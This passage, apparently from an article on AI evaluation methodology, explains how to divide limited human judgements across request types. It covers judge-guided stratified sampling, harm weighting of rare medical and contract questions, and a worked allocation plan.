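Researchers can use a model to estimate where answers are likely to vary before anyone judges them. Liu, Liu and colleagues had a small model answer each question ten times, then sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers differed in meaning. They assumed that questions the small model answers inconsistently are also harder for the larger model they wanted to test. Each group's share of the judgements depended on its size and on how consistent the small model's answers were. The formula deliberately kept differences in sampling rate small, so no group is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another.

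They compared this with other rules on 3,000 exam questions, using between 50 and 800 labels. The figures are mean squared errors as a percentage of the error from picking questions at random.

| Division among the five groups | Average error |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Square root of size | 86.3% |
| Guided by the small model | 83.7% |
| Ideal, using the true variances | 82.8% |

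The guided rule came close to the ideal, but the square-root rule, which uses only group size, achieved more than half of the improvement over proportional division. It probably did well because it gave fewer labels to a large group of easy questions whose answers hardly varied. The groups are levels of difficulty within one exam, not request types, and every question has a known answer. Even the ideal division reduced the squared error by only 17%, or the typical error by about 9%.

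Evaluators already use an automatic judge's scores to correct their estimates, and the scores can also help them choose which items people should judge. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured these two benefits separately. They used three collections of human preferences and a set of human judgements on whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. Because every human judgement already existed, the researchers could hide them all, reveal only those a method selected, and compare its estimate with the result from all the judgements.

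The largest reliable gain came from sorting the answers into ten groups by the judge's score, having people grade the same fraction of each group, and averaging the human grades. Without the ten groups, the mean squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large on the preference data and up to three times as large for the question-answering systems. With the groups, the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

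Sending more human judgements to groups where the judge seemed uncertain was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from 49.5% less error to 71.7% more. In the best case, people agreed completely in the five lowest-scoring groups, so human judgements were more useful elsewhere. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in the top group were good, so the rule cut that group from 25 human judgements to 5, but people approved only 77% of its answers.

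This is a serious risk for rare request types, because a judge that misses wrong dosages will give high confidence to the medicine answers that a pharmacist should read. The owner can still use the judge to group medicine answers by score and sample each group in proportion to its size. With 86 judgements, there should be only a few groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that, with 100 labels on one preference data set, five score groups per task category gave better results than ten, which left most groups with two labels each.

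They also tested a pilot that used a fifth of the labels. The division based on the pilot was worse than the judge-guided one for all 19 systems. An equal mixture of the two divisions beat the judge-guided one for 17 systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data. The mixture's 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Reusing pilot grades can also bias the estimate. A group whose pilot contains too few failures by chance gets few further judgements, so most of the error remains, whereas a group whose pilot contains too many gets more judgements, which dilute the error.

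The right division also depends on how the owner will use the grades. If the owner uses human grades to correct an automatic judge, the relevant σ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives a version of Neyman allocation that sends more human grading to groups where those errors vary most. If the judge is always wrong by the same amount on a request type, a few human grades are enough to measure the error and correct it.

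An evaluator choosing between models needs grades that separate the candidates. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) describes a method that selects the requests most informative about which model is best, and reports that it needed up to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest alternative. But more accurate scores do not guarantee a better choice. In the study by Liu, Zou and colleagues, judge-guided sampling with 250 labels per system made most systems' scores more accurate, but it identified the best system less often than proportional sampling did (97.2% of trials versus 99.1%).

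### Common requests or rare ones?

The main argument for judging common requests is that each judgement affects more people. Email editing has 120 times the traffic of medicine. If judgements help the owner reduce email failures from 5% to 4%, users receive 6,000 fewer bad answers per million requests of all types. Halving the medicine failure rate would prevent 750. A medicine failure would have to be eight times as harmful as an email failure for the two improvements to be equally valuable.

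But extra judgements on common types soon add little. Going from 939 to 1,200 email judgements lowers the standard error from 0.71 to 0.63 points. The first 86 medicine judgements give evaluators a usable estimate for a type they would otherwise know almost nothing about.

More users also make rare requests than the traffic share suggests. Contract and medicine questions together make up 5% of the assistant's requests. If a user sends 30 requests and each has an independent 5% chance of being one of these, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. At the assistant's failure rates, the same user has about a 22% chance of getting at least one bad answer to a contract or medicine question, compared with about 83% for email and programming requests.

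Real users do not choose independently. In *Anatomy of the Long Tail* (2010), Goel, Broder and colleagues studied film and music ratings, web searches and browsing to test whether a minority of people account for the demand for rare items. They found that nearly everyone chooses something rare now and then. For example, 89% of Netflix users had rated at least one film outside the 3,000 most popular, which is roughly the number a large DVD shop would stock.

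Their data also show that some people choose rare items much more often than others. For 63% of Netflix users, at least 90% of the films they rated were among those 3,000. A model in which everyone chose at random in proportion to popularity predicted only 14%. The 79% figure is therefore probably too high. If half of the assistant's users made all the rare requests, and these were 10% of each such user's requests, about 48% of all users would make at least one rare request in 30.

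Goel and colleagues calculated what would happen if a web search engine served the most common queries and failed on the rest. When the share of queries served rose from 95% to 96%, the share of users who had at least 90% of their queries served rose from 80% to 86%. The researchers assumed that users are content whenever the engine covers their query, and they left out people who made fewer than ten searches in the month. Film ratings and searches from before 2010 are only indirect evidence about AI assistants, but they support counting how many different users make a rare request, as well as how many requests there are.

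The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because moving a few dozen judgements from a thousand on email edits to a rare type greatly improves the estimate for the rare type and barely worsens the one for email edits. The conflict is more serious when there are hundreds of rare types, or when each rare judgement requires an expensive specialist.

### Who should set the harm weights?

The weight of 100 for medicine failures was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. A weight of 10 would give medicine 173 of the 2,000 judgements, and a weight of 1,000 would give it 1,809. No sample of answers can show which weight is right, because the weight represents how much worse one outcome is than another.

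Pharmacists and lawyers can say what is likely to happen after a wrong answer in their field, and how often someone else would catch the mistake. But they have no special authority on how much worse a harmful drug interaction is than a lost deposit. The people who would suffer the harm should have a say in that comparison. The team that built the model should not set the weights alone, because a request type with a low weight gets few judgements, which leaves little evidence of the model's failures on it.

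Evaluators should set the weights before seeing any results and publish them with the failure rate for each type, so that readers who disagree can apply their own. It also helps to weight individual failures by severity instead of weighting whole types, because omitting a minor side effect and recommending a lethal dosage are both failures on medicine questions but should not count the same.

If the parties cannot agree on how many bad emails equal one wrong dosage, they may still agree on how much uncertainty they would accept. Estimating the failure rate for medicine with a standard error of 3 points, for example, takes about 230 judgements. Morikawa and colleagues warn that dividing judgements to optimise a single average can neglect groups that matter for safety or fairness. They recommend that the evaluator set a minimum number of judgements for each group and fix the measures for important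 groups in advance.

### Finding people and requests

Recruited communities can supply judgements that ordinary traffic does not. Basque appears about 1,000 times less often than English in a large public collection of web pages. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues invited Basque speakers to compare models on requests the speakers wrote themselves. In 14 days, about 1,680 people supplied 12,890 preferences, or roughly eight each. They judged content and language separately because some models did not write fluent Basque. If the two verdicts conflicted, they also answered a question on overall quality.

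Most participants had a university degree and a high level of Basque, so the results may not reflect what learners or less educated speakers need. Sainz and colleagues also offered prizes for activity, which attracted people who voted quickly and carelessly to win them, and had to find and ban these voters. An organiser could reduce careless voting by rewarding a fixed number of careful judgements instead of the highest count.

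Even this effort addresses only rarity of language. If the 12,890 preferences were spread evenly over 400 topics, each topic would have about 32, so Basque questions about medicine would still be a coverage gap.

Paid specialists suit request types that require professional knowledge. If a pharmacist takes ten minutes to check an answer, checking the 86 medicine answers assigned by the square-root rule takes about 14 hours, and checking the 500 assigned by equal division takes about 83. Experts often disagree, so the owner should have a second pharmacist grade some of the same answers. Most of the pharmacists' time should still go to new answers, because grading an answer twice reveals nothing about how the assistant handles other questions.

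**Written and synthetic requests** help when the logs contain too few real ones, or when the owner cannot show private medical questions to outside graders. Specialists can write requests, or a model can generate them from a description or a few real examples. But these requests may differ from what users send. A pharmacist who writes a question about a drug interaction will probably name both drugs correctly and give the dose, while a worried user may misspell one, forget the other and mention only at the end that the patient is a child. Specialists may also prefer interesting cases, which make the failure rate look higher than it is in real traffic.

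The owner can test for such differences on a type that has enough real requests. But with 100 real contract questions and 100 written for the test, the owner could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more in the failure rate. A smaller gap could go unnoticed, and the result for contracts may not hold for medicine. It is safest to report results on written requests separately and leave them out of the traffic-weighted average.

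### A working routine

An evaluator can combine these rules by setting aside some judgements for each purpose. Here is one possible plan for the invented assistant. The numbers in the first row are averages because random samples vary.

| Purpose | Email | Programming | Contracts | Medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 840 | 490 | 63 | 7 | 1,400 |
| Reaching a minimum of 100 per type | 0 | 0 | 37 | 93 | 130 |
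| High-harm types | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Held back | | | | | 270 |
| All judgements | | | | | 2,000 |

1. **Random traffic.** These judgements show how the assistant performs for its actual mix of users. They can also reveal new kinds of request and mistakes in the sorting, which a sample drawn only from known types would miss.
2. **A minimum per type.** A hundred judgements keep the standard error of any failure rate at or below 5 points. A type without enough real requests gets written ones, which the owner reports separately.
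3. **High-harm types.** The extra 200 judgements bring medicine to 300, enough to rule out a rate of lethal dosages above about 1% if the pharmacist finds none.
4. **Judgements held back.** The owner uses these to recheck types that look bad, with fresh answers. If nothing needs rechecking, they go to random traffic.

Before the held-back judgements are used, the standard error is 0.64 points for the average, 3.6 for contracts and 2.6 for medicine. The owner can combine a type's random and targeted judgements into one estimate, as long as the owner picked both at random from that type's real requests.

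With 400 types, 2,000 judgements can bring at most 20 to the minimum of 100, so the owner needs a rule for the rest. Two small types can share one estimate if they are close in meaning, need the same expertise to grade and would cause similar harm when the assistant fails. Employment and tenancy contracts might meet these conditions, but questions about vitamins and blood thinners would not, even though both concern pharmacy products. The owner should decide which types to merge before seeing the grades, because merging them afterwards makes it easy to hide a bad result in a larger group.

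If the owner can neither collect the minimum number of judgements for a type nor merge it with another, the results should list it as "not measured", with its traffic share and the number of judgements it received. Leaving the entry blank or using the overall average would suggest that the assistant does about as well on that type as on others. The owner should also publish the combined traffic share of all unmeasured types, and customers can ask for judgements on the ones they plan to use.
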